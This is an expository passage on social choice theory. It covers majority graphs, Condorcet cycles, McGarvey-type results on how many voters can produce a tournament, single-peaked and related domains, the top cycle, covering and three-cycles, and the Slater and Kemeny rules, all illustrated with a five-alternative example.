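# The majority graph and the uncovered set in social choice

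## From ranked ballots to a majority graph

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In the standard setting, each voter ranks a finite number of alternatives (candidates, bills, sites for a new school) from best to worst, and a voting rule takes all the rankings and returns a winner, or several if they tie. The majority graph summarizes the rankings. It has a point for each alternative and an arrow, or arc, from x to y whenever x beats y, meaning that more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. Many voting rules depend only on this graph. If one alternative beats every other, nearly all of these rules elect it. If none does, the rules may choose different winners. The central way of choosing in that case is the uncovered set, which consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. An alternative x covers y if x beats both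 y and every alternative that y beats.

Pairs are a natural place to start because the case for majority rule is strong when there are only two alternatives. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule satisfies a few weak conditions, including equal treatment of the voters and of the two alternatives. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein add in *Tournament Solutions* that almost all common voting rules meet May's conditions, so these rules all agree on two alternatives, and problems arise only when there are three or more.

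### Ballots, pairs and ties

The list of all the voters' rankings is the profile. Assume for now that the rankings are strict, so that no voter holds two alternatives equal. For alternatives x and y, let n(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. The margin of x over y is then

n(x, y) − n(y, x).

If the margin of x over y is positive, x beats y and the graph has an arc from x to y. If the margin is zero, the two tie and the graph has no arc between them. When the number of voters is odd and all rankings are strict, no two alternatives can tie, so exactly one arc joins each pair. Such a graph is called a tournament, after the round robin in sport, where everyone plays everyone else once.

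The dominion of x is the set of alternatives that x beats, and its dominators are the alternatives that beat x. A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other alternative. There is at most one of each, since two of either kind would have to beat each other.

The usual argument for electing a Condorcet winner, which *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) repeats, is about stability. If the rule picks anybody else, a majority of voters prefer the same replacement and can overthrow the choice by acting together. This doesn't prove that the Condorcet winner is best for the group, since a minority may care far more about the outcome than the majority does, but it explains why so many theorists treat electing the Condorcet winner as a starting point. Rules that do so whenever there is one are called Condorcet extensions. Researchers have catalogued dozens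 of them, which differ only in what they choose when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Condorcet's paradox

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet knew in 1785 that there might be no Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats each of the others in a majority vote. Harvey Mudd College's *Social Choice and the Condorcet Paradox* gives an example with just three voters and three candidates. Voter 1 ranks A over B over C, voter 2 ranks B over C over A, and voter 3 ranks C over A over B. A beats B with the support of voters 1 and 3, B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3, each time by two votes to one.

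A closed chain of majority victories like this one is called a majority cycle. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. The cycle arises, even though no individual ranking is circular, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

Condorcet's own example, in a passage of his *Essai* that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, had 60 voters. The ballots work out to 23 for A B C, 17 for B C A, 2 for B A C, 10 for C A B and 8 for C B A. Then A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. This is the same cycle as before, with very unequal majorities.

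This did not much bother Condorcet. By Barnett's account, he took such "contradictory systems" to indicate uncertainty in the voters' opinions, and he proposed accepting the majorities in order of size and disregarding the smallest ones that prevented a result. Here that means dropping A's 33–27 victory over B, which leaves B on top. His instructions for more than three candidates are vague, and scholars have complained about them ever since. His method for resolving a cycle also uses the sizes of the majorities, which are not in the majority graph.

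Five candidates make ten pairs, and if each pair can go either way, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of pairwise wins. Only 120 match a ranking of the five candidates, and the other 904 all contain a cycle.

### Five alternatives and three ballots

One of those 904 patterns will serve as an example from here on. There are five alternatives, a to e, and three voters, whose ballots read from best to worst:

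- Ballot 1: a b c d e
- Ballot 2: d a e b c
- Ballot 3: c e b d a

Each cell of the next table gives the alternative that stands higher on that ballot.

| Pair | Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a | b | a beats b |
| a, c | a | a | c | a beats c |
| a, d | a | d | d | d beats a |
| a, e | a | a | e | a beats e |
| b, c | b | b | c | b beats c |
| b, d | b | d | b | b beats d |
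| b, e | b | e | e | e beats b |
| c, d | c | d | c | c beats d |
| c, e | c | e | c | c beats e |
| d, e | d | d | e | d beats e |

All ten results are 2–1, so every margin is 1. Sorting the arcs by alternative gives the dominions and dominators:

| Alternative | Dominion | Dominators | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d | 3 |
| b | c, d | a, e | 2 |
| c | d, e | a, b | 2 |
| d | a, e | b, c | 2 |
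| e | b | a, c, d | 1 |

A Condorcet winner would need four wins, but a has only three because voters 2 and 3 both prefer d to a. There is no Condorcet loser either, since e beats b. The majority graph also contains cycles. For example, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a.

The example is a tournament because the number of voters, three, is odd. Suppose a fourth voter submits the ballot e d c b a, the exact reverse of ballot 1. Ballots 1 and 4 cancel on every pair, so an arc remains only where ballots 2 and 3 agree. They agree on two pairs, d over a and e over b. The other eight pairs tie, so the graph has two arcs instead of ten. Ties complicate almost every definition in the field, and most of the theory was first worked out for tournaments.

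### What a rule needs from the ballots

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by the information they require, and theorists still use these classes. *Choosing from a Weighted Tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) places a rule in class C1 if its result depends only on the majority graph, in C2 if it also needs the sizes of the pairwise majorities, and in C3 if it needs more than that. C1 rules are also called majoritarian.

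The most familiar C1 rule is Copeland's, which elects the alternative with the most pairwise wins, a in the example. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) lists it as majoritarian, along with the Condorcet winner, the uncovered set and the top cycle (the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat everything outside it).

The Borda count belongs to C2. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, so among five alternatives a first place is worth 4 points and a last place 0. The total score of x is the sum of n(x, y) over all rivals y, so the pairwise counts are enough to compute it. The majority graph alone is not enough, as Condorcet's two cycles show. The three-voter and 60-voter profiles have the same majority graph, so any rule that depends only on the graph must give the same result for both. Under Borda, however, all three candidates tie with 3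 points each in the three-voter profile, while B wins alone in the 60-voter profile with 69 points to A's 58 and C's 53.

Plurality, which elects whoever has the most first places, is in C3. That may look odd, since a plurality ballot contains so little. But first places are a fact about whole rankings, and pairwise counts don't determine the rankings, a point that *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) also makes about rules of the C2 type. To see it in the running example, add two voters to the original three, with ballots a b c d e and e d c b a. The two cancel, every 2–1 result becomes 3–2, and a wins under plurality with two first places. Now let the two extra ballots be d c b a e and e a b c d instead. They cancel as well, so all ten pairwise counts are exactly what they were a moment ago. This time d wins. (So the three classes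 are not a ladder from rules that use little of the ballot to rules that use a lot. They measure what a rule needs beyond pairwise comparisons.)

Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice, is in C3 for a similar reason. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, give an example with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R. In it, 37% of voters rank D M R, 3% rank D R M, 32% rank R M D and 28% rank M R D. M is eliminated first and R wins, although M would beat either opponent head to head. Suppose 3% of the electorate now move M from just below R to just above R. If they are the Democrats who ranked D R M, R still wins. If they are Republicans who ranked R M D, R now has the fewest first places and is eliminated,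 and M wins. Both changes produce the same margins, so the margins alone do not determine the winner.

Definitions of C2 differ slightly. Fishburn's used the raw counts n(x, y). De Donder and colleagues use margins, because every C2 rule they knew of in the literature needed only those. Like Fishburn, they exclude C1 rules from C2, while Ding and colleagues include them. With strict rankings and a known number of voters, counts and margins carry the same information, because n(x, y) is half the sum of the number of voters and the margin. If voters may leave candidates tied or unranked, the margin no longer determines the counts. For example, a margin of 2 can mean 2–0 with everyone else indifferent, or 4–2. Ding and colleagues show that the choice of measure matters in practice, using the 2007 council election in the Govan ward of Glasgow. The rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat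 is smallest selects Dornan there if the size of a defeat is its margin, and Flanagan if it is the number of votes on the winning side. The running example has strict ballots, so counts and margins are interchangeable and "margin-based" is an adequate name for C2.

### When the graph forces a tie

Most theorists want voting rules to be neutral, meaning that if the alternatives swap names, the winners swap names too and nothing else changes. A tournament solution is a neutral C1 rule, applied to tournaments, that always returns at least one winner. This definition is loose enough to include the rule that declares every alternative a winner. Some authors also require a tournament solution to elect only the Condorcet winner when one exists, but Brandt and colleagues do not.

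If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a neutral C1 rule must return all three as winners. Rename A as B, B as C and C as A. The arc from A to B becomes the arc from B to C, which becomes the arc from C to A, which becomes the arc from A to B. The graph is unchanged, so a C1 rule must return the same winners. But by neutrality, the winners must also be renamed. So if A wins, so does B; if B wins, so does C; and if C wins, so does A. Since the rule must return at least one winner, it returns all three.

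This argument does not depend on the size of the majorities among Condorcet's 60 voters. B's 24-vote margin over C and A's 6-vote margin over B are the same kind of arc, so a neutral C1 rule has to declare a three-way tie. If the group needs a single winner, it must use something outside the graph, such as the margins, a lottery or the vote of a chair. This covers almost all there is to say about three alternatives without majority ties. Of the eight possible tournaments, six have a Condorcet winner and the other two are cycles, for which a neutral C1 rule must declare a three-way tie.

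With more alternatives, the graph can have a cycle but no symmetry. In the running example, any renaming of the alternatives changes the graph. Only a has three wins and only e has one, so a renaming that preserved the graph would have to keep both names. Among the other three, b beats c and d, and c beats d, so they would have to keep their names too. Because the graph distinguishes all five alternatives, neutrality forces no tie, and a neutral C1 rule could elect any one of them or any combination.

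That freedom makes it difficult to choose a winner. Copeland's rule chooses a because it has the most wins, but two out of three voters prefer d to a. Two out of three also prefer b to d, and c to d, but b and c each lose to other alternatives. The standard rules weigh such objections differently. Brandt and colleagues report that, on a tournament with four alternatives, different solutions select one, two, three and all four of them. What should a rule choose when no alternative beats all the others, and how much of that choice can the majority graph determine without further information about the voters?

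## Which majority graphs can occur, and how many voters they take

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters can produce every possible majority graph, with or without ties. This makes it harder to design a rule that depends only on the majority graph than if only some graphs could occur. His proof is short and gives the ballots explicitly.

### Two voters for every arc

Take any graph on m alternatives in which at most one arc joins each pair. The construction, which Brandt and colleagues set out, uses two voters per arc. For an arc from x to y, list the other alternatives in any order as z₁, z₂, …, zₘ₋₂. The two voters then rank

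- x y z₁ z₂ … zₘ₋₂
- zₘ₋₂ … z₂ z₁ x y

The two voters for an arc from x to y both prefer x to y, and they disagree about every other pair. The first ranks x and y above all the other alternatives, the second ranks them below, and the two voters rank the other alternatives in opposite orders. So together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and nothing to any other margin. Once every arc has its two voters, x beats y by two votes whenever the graph has an arc from x to y, and alternatives with no arc between them tie.

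In the running example, the arc from d to a would get the two ballots d a b c e and e c b d a. The ten arcs would take 20 voters, although three ballots produced the same graph earlier. For a tournament, adding one voter with any ranking makes the number of voters odd and changes no arc, because a single vote cannot overturn a margin of 2.

A C1 rule therefore has to work for every majority graph. If it behaves badly on some tournament, it also behaves badly in some election, possibly one with few voters. In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) found that five voters are enough to produce a tournament on 24 alternatives that had disproved a conjecture in social choice theory.

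### How the number of voters grows

McGarvey's method uses m(m − 1) voters to produce a tournament on m alternatives. Richard Stearns reduced this to m + 2 in 1959, and *A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012) reduced it to m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1. With 1,000 alternatives, the three bounds are 999,000, 1,002 and 992. In 1964, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser showed that some constant times m/log m is enough, which is far fewer when m is large. Fiol points out that their method, unlike those of McGarvey and Stearns, does not give an explicit set of ballots.

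No method can do better than order m/log m, because there are too many tournaments. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs can go either way, which makes 2^(m(m−1)/2) tournaments. Each voter has m! possible rankings, so k voters have at most (m!)^k profiles, and each profile produces just one graph. If k voters can produce every tournament, then

(m!)^k ≥ 2^(m(m−1)/2).

Since m! is less than m^m, taking logarithms gives k > (m − 1)/(2 log₂ m). For 1,000 alternatives, that is more than 50 voters. Stearns proved a sharper version of this lower bound. Together with the result of Erdős and Moser, it determines the order of growth.

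The same inequality also limits which tournaments a committee of fixed size k can produce. As the number of alternatives grows, the right side eventually exceeds the left, and from then on there are tournaments the committee cannot produce, however its members rank the alternatives. Let N(k) be the smallest number of alternatives for which such a tournament exists. Only odd k matter for tournaments, because if an even number of voters produces one, every margin is even and nonzero, so it is at least 2, and removing any one voter leaves the graph unchanged.

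### Committees of three

Two voters can produce only arcs on which they agree, and their agreements cannot form a cycle. A third voter decides the pairs on which the first two differ. In the running example, ballots 1 and 2 agree on five pairs (a over b, c and e; b over c; d over e). Ballot 3 settles the other five, including d over a, and adding these arcs creates the cycles. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that three voters can produce a tournament if and only if its arcs can be divided into the agreements of some two voters and a remainder that has no cycle and can be redirected to form a transitive relation.

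N(3) is 8. In 2009, David Shepardson and Craig Tovey found a tournament on eight alternatives that three voters cannot produce, and in 2013 Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger checked by computer that three voters can produce every tournament on seven. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, extended the count to eleven alternatives. In the table, tournaments that differ only in the names of the alternatives count as one.

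| Alternatives | Tournaments | Beyond three voters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29% |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 58% |

With up to seven alternatives, the majority graph does not show how many people voted. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2015) gives an example with five voters and six alternatives. Its margins range from 1 to 5, and three different ballots produce the same tournament.

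### Committees of five

Nobody knows the exact value of N(5). In July 2026 Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed that it lies between 12 and 38, and in September their companion paper narrowed the range to between 13 and 22. These bounds rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Result for five voters | How the authors established it |
|---|---|
| They miss some tournament on 38 alternatives | Counting, by hand |
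| They miss a particular tournament on 43 | An argument by hand, finished by an exhaustive computer check |
| They miss particular tournaments on 23 and on 22 | Computer search, with machine-checkable proofs for some |
| They produce every tournament on 11, and then on 12 | Computer search through all cases |

The basic counting argument already shows that five voters cannot produce every tournament on 41 alternatives, because there are 2^820 tournaments but fewer than 2^816 sets of five ballots, ignoring who casts which. To get down to 38, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan count only the most balanced tournaments, in which half the alternatives have 19 wins and half have 18. Four of the ballots and each alternative's number of wins are enough to determine the tournament. The four ballots settle every pair they don't split 2–2, and the fifth voter decides the split pairs. The alternative the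 fifth voter ranks last loses all its split pairs, so it must already have all its wins. Placing such an alternative last, crediting its opponents in the split pairs with wins over it, and repeating with the rest yields at most one tournament. Since there are far fewer ways to fill in four ballots than five, five voters can produce fewer than 2^624.7 of these balanced tournaments, and there are more than 2^625.5.

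This proves that some tournament on 38 alternatives cannot be the majority graph of five voters, but it does not identify the tournament. Until 2026 the smallest explicit example had more than 600 million alternatives. The new examples on 43 and 23 alternatives are Paley tournaments. In these, the alternatives are numbered from 0 to q − 1, where q is a prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and u beats v whenever v − u is a nonzero square modulo q. For q = 7 the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 0 beats 1, 2 and 4, 1 beats 2, 3 and 5, and so on. Every alternative beats exactly half of the others, and the number of alternatives that both members of a pair beat is the same for every pair.

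Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) showed in the companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, that five voters cannot produce the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives. Their search took 22 hours on a laptop, whereas Bachmeier and colleagues had run a general-purpose solver for six weeks without an answer. The search picks five of the alternatives and lists the 8,031 ways in which five voters can rank them with the right majorities. Symmetry reduces these to 2,591 starting points. From each one, the program inserts the other 18 alternatives into the ballots one at a time and backtracks whenever a majority is wrong. None leads to a complete profile. The same method found nine tournaments on 22 alternatives that five voters cannot produce. Eight come from removing one alternative from other, equally balanced tournaments on 23, and the ninth comes from reversing one arc in one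 of those eight. A separate program has rechecked the proofs for the Paley tournament on 23 and for two of the nine.

The first version of the companion paper conjectured that N(5) = 23, but the tournaments on 22 alternatives disproved this. Whether N(5) is exactly 22 is still open. The authors found no example on 21 alternatives, but they looked mostly at tournaments closely related to the known examples, and there are about 3 × 10⁴³ tournaments of that size.

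They also found that five voters can produce the Paley tournament on 19 alternatives, but only if at least one pair is decided 4–1 rather than 3–2. Although the majority graph omits the margins, the graph and the number of voters together can sometimes rule out certain margins.

### Predictability

Why are some tournaments out of reach? Shepardson and Tovey's answer uses a game between two players, whom Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan call Alice and Bob. Alice picks an arc of the tournament and Bob, at the same time, picks a ranking of the alternatives. Bob wins if his ranking puts the winner of Alice's arc above the loser. The game is zero-sum, and both players may randomize. The predictability α* of the tournament is Bob's chance of winning under best play:

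α* = max over Bob's lotteries of (min over arcs of the chance that his ranking agrees with the arc).

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Alice can hold Bob to exactly this number with a suitable lottery over arcs.

Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking agrees with all three arcs, so if Alice picks each arc with probability 1/3, Bob wins at most 2/3 of the time. If Bob picks each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with probability 1/3, he wins with probability 2/3 against any arc, so α* = 2/3. Bob's lottery is the same as drawing a ballot uniformly at random from Condorcet's three-voter electorate. In general, α* is the largest share such that some electorate, of any size, produces the tournament with at least that share of voters supporting each arc.

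This gives a way to rule out committee sizes. If k voters produce a tournament and k is odd, at least (k + 1)/2 of them support each arc, so α* must be at least (k + 1)/(2k), which is 2/3 for three voters and 3/5 for five. The 96 tournaments on eight alternatives that three voters cannot produce all have α* below 2/3, because each contains the same pattern of 20 arcs and no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them. Alice can pick one of those 20 arcs at random and hold Bob to at most 13/20, which is less than 2/3.

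Shepardson and Tovey asked whether passing the test is also enough. It isn't. By computer, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found exactly 1,013 tournaments on ten alternatives with predictability 2/3 that no three voters produce, and none on fewer. One of their examples on eleven alternatives makes the failure easier to see. Six voters produce it with every majority at 4–2, which is a share of exactly 2/3, but no three ballots achieve 2–1 or better on every pair. Bob can mix six rankings in equal parts, whereas a committee of three has room for only three. (Removing any one of the six leaves a majority of at least 3–2 everywhere, so five voters are enough.)

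With three voters, the conjecture can fail only at the threshold of 2/3, since a tournament with any cycle has predictability at most 2/3. With five voters, it also fails above the threshold, as the Paley tournament on 43 alternatives shows. This tournament has 903 arcs, and the best ranking agrees with 543 of them. Because some symmetry of the tournament takes any arc to any other, Alice can do no better than to pick an arc uniformly at random, so α* = 543/903, or about 0.6013, which is just above the threshold of 3/5.

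The proof that five voters cannot produce it starts by hand. Each arc needs at least three supporters, so the five ballots must agree with arcs at least 3 × 903 = 2,709 times in total. No ranking agrees with more than 543 arcs, so five ballots can reach at most 2,715, and at least two of the voters must agree with 542 or 543 arcs each. Now consider any three alternatives in a cycle. At most two voters oppose each arc, which allows six oppositions in all. Every voter opposes at least one of the three arcs, which accounts for five, so at most one voter can oppose two. The two near-best voters must therefore never both oppose two arcs of the same cycle. A computer search through the more than 1.6 billion rankings that agree with at least 542 arcs found no two that satisfy this condition. Among the candidate pairs it examined in full, even the closest violated the condition on 68 cycles.

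### Ballots that rule out cycles

The results so far allow voters to rank the alternatives in any way. If their rankings share enough structure, cycles disappear, along with most of the variety in the possible majority graphs.

Duncan Black described the best-known structure, single-peaked ballots, in 1948. The alternatives lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to check, which is that no voter ranks the middle one of any three alternatives below both of the others. The running example fails this condition however the alternatives are ordered along the line. Among a, b and d, the first voter ranks d last, the second ranks b last and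 the third ranks a last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

With an odd number of single-peaked ballots, the median voter's favorite is always the Condorcet winner. Suppose the voters are ordered from left to right by their favorites, and let x be the median voter's favorite. If y lies to the left of x, the median voter and everyone further right prefer x to y, and they form a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped applies if y lies to the right of x. The ballots remain single-peaked when x is removed, so the remaining alternatives also have a Condorcet winner. Repeating this step produces a complete majority ranking with no cycle.

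The median voter can change as winners are removed. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three ballots on the line a, b, c, d: a b c d, b c d a and c b a d. The voters' favorites are a, b and c, so the median favorite, b, beats every other alternative. Among the remaining three, c wins, and then a beats d. The majority ranking is therefore b c a d, which no voter submitted.

Ballots are single-crossing if the voters can be arranged in a line so that the preference between any two alternatives switches at most once along it. An example is a b c, then c a b, then c b a. The preference between a and b switches after the second voter, and the preferences for the other two pairs switch after the first. With an odd number of voters, the median voter is always on the larger side of the switch, so the majority ranking is that voter's ballot, here c a b. These three ballots are not single-peaked,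 since each alternative comes last once. The three single-peaked ballots above are not single-crossing, because none of them matches the majority ranking.

Amartya Sen's value restriction covers both. Every set of three alternatives must contain one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. With strict ballots, this condition holds exactly when no three voters rank some three alternatives x y z, y z x and z x y. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two of these majorities share a voter. A voter in the first two ranks x y z, and the other two pairs contain voters who rank y z x and z x y. So value restriction rules out cycles of three, and a tournament without cycles of three has no cycles at all.

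Suppose two voters rank a b c, and three others rank a c b, b c a and c b a respectively. Candidate a is polarizing, since every voter ranks it first or last. The profile is therefore value-restricted, although it is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing. Candidate a beats b and c, and b beats c, each by 3–2.

An even number of voters makes ties possible again. If two voters rank b a c and two rank c b a, the ballots are single-peaked on the line a, b, c. Everyone prefers b to a, but c ties with both. The arcs still form no cycle, but the graph no longer gives a ranking.

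These conditions rule out most rankings. With the alternatives on a fixed line, a single-peaked ballot must rank one of the two ends last, one of the two ends of what remains next-to-last, and so on. This permits 2^(m−1) rankings of m alternatives, or 16 out of 120 for five alternatives and 512 out of 3,628,800 for ten. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) recounts an old conjecture that no set of rankings guaranteed to avoid cycles could be larger. Peter Fishburn found larger ones, and Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, used a supercomputer to show that the maximum grows at least as fast as 2.198^m, which is still a vanishing fraction of all m! rankings as m grows.

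The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Three voters with x y z, one with y z x and one with z x y violate value restriction, but the majority ranking is still x y z. Cycles can also occur under weaker kinds of structure, such as when the alternatives lie on a circle, or when voters and alternatives are points in a plane and each voter prefers whichever alternative is nearer. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with at most four alternatives satisfies one definition of two-dimensional single-peakedness.

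### Existence and frequency

McGarvey's theorem proves that for any given graph, some electorate produces it, but does not establish how likely a real electorate is to do so. The electorate in his proof is extremely artificial, with voters in nearly opposed pairs and every victory by two votes. Likewise, the earlier count of 904 cyclic patterns out of 1,024 would give the chance of a cycle among five alternatives only if every tournament were equally likely. That would require the ten pairwise results to be independent, with each equally likely to go either way, and real ballots don't behave like that.

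Bachmeier and colleagues generated tournaments on 21 alternatives in several ways, 30 each time, and computed the smallest electorate that could have produced each one. The average was 5.00 voters for tournaments drawn uniformly at random, and 4.47 for the majorities of 51 ballots drawn uniformly at random. It was 2.87 when they placed 51 voters and the alternatives at random in a plane and had voters prefer nearer alternatives. They also took 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data whose sources range from elections to sushi surveys and had between 4 and about 44,000 voters. Five voters or fewer could have produced every one of these except a tournament on 242 alternatives, for which their solver found no answer within a day. By the counting argument, almost all tournaments of that size need more than five voters.

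## How cycles are arranged inside a majority graph

Voters can produce any tournament, but the alternatives in a tournament always divide into separate blocks that form a ranking, and each cycle stays inside a single block.

### Blocks in a line

An alternative x reaches another, y, if a chain of arcs leads from x to y, as when x beats u, u beats v and v beats y. Two alternatives are in the same block if each reaches the other. Graph theorists call such a block strongly connected. A block may consist of a single alternative.

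All arcs between two blocks point the same way. Suppose x and x′ belong to one block and y and y′ to another, and that x beats y but y′ beats x′. Then y reaches y′, which beats x′, which reaches x. So x and y reach each other and must belong to the same block, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, the blocks cannot beat one another in a cycle. They can therefore be ordered so that every member of an earlier block beats every member of a later one.

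The running example is a single block, but removing either d or b splits it. Without d, alternative a beats the other three, which form the cycle b, c, e, so the blocks are {a} and {b, c, e}. Without b, the blocks are {a, c, d} and {e}.

The first block is the top cycle, the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat everything outside it. To see this, let D be any nonempty set whose members all beat everything outside D. No arc enters D, so nothing outside D can reach a member of D. But the members of the first block reach every alternative, so they all belong to D. The top cycle is also the set of alternatives that reach all the others. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, note that several people invented the top cycle independently, which is why it is also called the Good set, the Smith set and GETCHA.

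The top cycle is easy to compute. Its members beat every outsider, and outsiders beat only other outsiders, so each member has more wins than any outsider. Brandt and colleagues therefore start with the Copeland winners and keep adding alternatives that beat one already in the set. In the running example, the procedure starts with a, then adds d because it beats a, b and c because they beat d, and e because it beats b. The top cycle has one member if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it has at least three, since in a set of two, one would beat the other and every outsider, making it a Condorcet winner.

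Brandt and Lederer count a majority tie as an arc in both directions. When a fourth voter cast the reverse of ballot 1 in the example, the only one-way arcs left were those from d to a and from e to b. Since c ties with every other alternative, a set that beats everything outside it must contain c and, for the same reason, all the others. The top cycle is therefore again all five alternatives.

### Long cycles contain short ones

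Any tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of three. In a cycle x₁, x₂, …, xₖ with at least four members, each member beats the next and the last beats the first. If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a three-cycle. If x₁ beats x₃, leaving out x₂ gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step on the shorter cycle must eventually produce a three-cycle.

The running example has a cycle through all five alternatives: a beats c, c beats e, e beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. Since a beats e, we can leave out c. Since a also beats b, we can leave out e, which leaves the three-cycle a, b, d. The argument works only if there is an arc between x₁ and x₃, so it fails when they tie. If four alternatives form a four-cycle in which both opposite pairs tie, there is no three-cycle.

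Moon (1966) stated in *On Subtournaments of a Tournament* that every alternative in a strongly connected tournament of m alternatives lies on a cycle of every length from 3 to m. He credited Leo Moser with the result that cycles of all these lengths exist, and Paul Camion with the result that one cycle passes through all m alternatives.

The proof builds the cycles one step at a time. Let v be any alternative. Since the tournament is strongly connected, some alternative that v beats must beat one that beats v, which gives a three-cycle through v. Suppose v lies on a cycle of length k < m.

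- If some alternative outside the cycle beats one of its members and loses to another, then somewhere along the cycle a member that beats it comes just before a member that loses to it. Insert it between them.
- If there is no such alternative, each outsider either beats the whole cycle or loses to all of it. Strong connection requires outsiders of both kinds, and some y that loses to the whole cycle must beat some z that beats the whole cycle. Replace any member other than v by y followed by z.

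Both steps give a cycle of length k + 1 through v. In the example, inserting a between d and e turns the cycle e, b, d into e, b, d, a. Inserting c between a and e then gives the five-cycle above.

This makes it hard to pick a winner from the top cycle by looking at cycles. If there is no Condorcet winner, every member lies on cycles of all possible lengths, so being on a cycle of any particular length does not distinguish one member from another.

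### Counting three-cycles

The number of three-cycles depends only on how many wins each alternative has. Three alternatives either form a cycle or have a ranking. If they have a ranking, exactly one of them beats the other two. An alternative with s wins plays that part in C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of alternatives it beats. So

number of three-cycles = C(m, 3) − sum of C(s, 2) over all alternatives.

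In the example, the win counts s are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the values of C(s, 2) are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 6. Subtracting these from the 10 triples leaves 4 three-cycles, which are a b d, a c d, b c e and b d e.

The wins always add up to m(m − 1)/2, and the sum of C(s, 2) is smallest when they are spread evenly. If m is odd, every alternative can have (m − 1)/2 wins, and the formula gives

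C(m, 3) − m(m − 1)(m − 3)/8 = (m³ − m)/24.

With five alternatives, the maximum is 5 three-cycles, and the running example has 4. For large m, the maximum is about a quarter of all triples, so even the most cyclic tournament ranks the alternatives in about three quarters of its triples. Moon showed in 1966 that a strongly connected tournament, which cannot be split into blocks, may have as few as m − 2 three-cycles. Such a tournament with 21 alternatives can have anywhere from 19 to 385 three-cycles among its 1,330 triples.

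### Arcs on no three-cycle

Suppose x beats y. The arc from x to y lies on a three-cycle if y beats some z that beats x. It lies on none if x beats everything that y beats, in which case x covers y. In *Uncovered Nodes and 3-Cycles in Tournaments*, Moon (1993) uses this to restate the uncovered set as the set of alternatives whose incoming arcs all lie on three-cycles.

The four three-cycles of the running example contain nine of its ten arcs. The arc from a to e is on none of them, because e beats only b, and a beats b too. So a covers e, and no other alternative covers anything. The arc from a to e does lie on longer cycles, such as a, e, b, d.

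The number of three-cycles does not determine whether such an arc exists. Moon builds a tournament from a three-cycle x, y, z and two more alternatives, p and q. Alternative p beats q, q beats x, y and z, and x, y and z each beat p. The win counts are again 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so there are four three-cycles, but every arc now lies on at least one of them and no alternative covers another. A rule that uses only win counts cannot distinguish the two tournaments.

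### Removing cycles by reversing arcs

Another way to deal with cycles is to overrule some of the majorities. Any ranking of the alternatives disagrees with the arcs that point from a lower-ranked alternative to a higher-ranked one. These arcs form a feedback arc set, and reversing them turns the tournament into that ranking, which has no cycles.

A Slater order is a ranking that reverses as few arcs as possible, and Slater's rule, from 1961, elects the alternatives at the top of the Slater orders. In the running example, the three-cycles a b d and b c e have no arc in common, so any ranking must reverse at least two arcs. No arc lies on more than two of the four three-cycles, so two reversals can break all four only if each breaks a different two. The only such pair is the arcs from d to a and from e to b. Reversing them gives the ranking a b c d e, which is therefore the unique Slater order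 and is also the first voter's ballot.

Brandt and colleagues point out that Copeland's rule requires less, since it selects the alternatives that need the fewest reversals to become a Condorcet winner, even if cycles remain among the other alternatives. Alternative a needs only one reversal.

Kemeny's rule, from 1959, starts from the ballots instead. A Kemeny order minimizes the total number of disagreements with the voters, where each voter contributes one disagreement for every pair that the order ranks the other way round. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, spells out why this is also a problem about reversing arcs. On any pair, a ranking that follows the majority disagrees with the minority, which is unavoidable. A ranking that goes against the majority disagrees with more voters, and the excess is the margin. So

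total disagreement = sum of all the minorities + sum of the margins of the reversed arcs.

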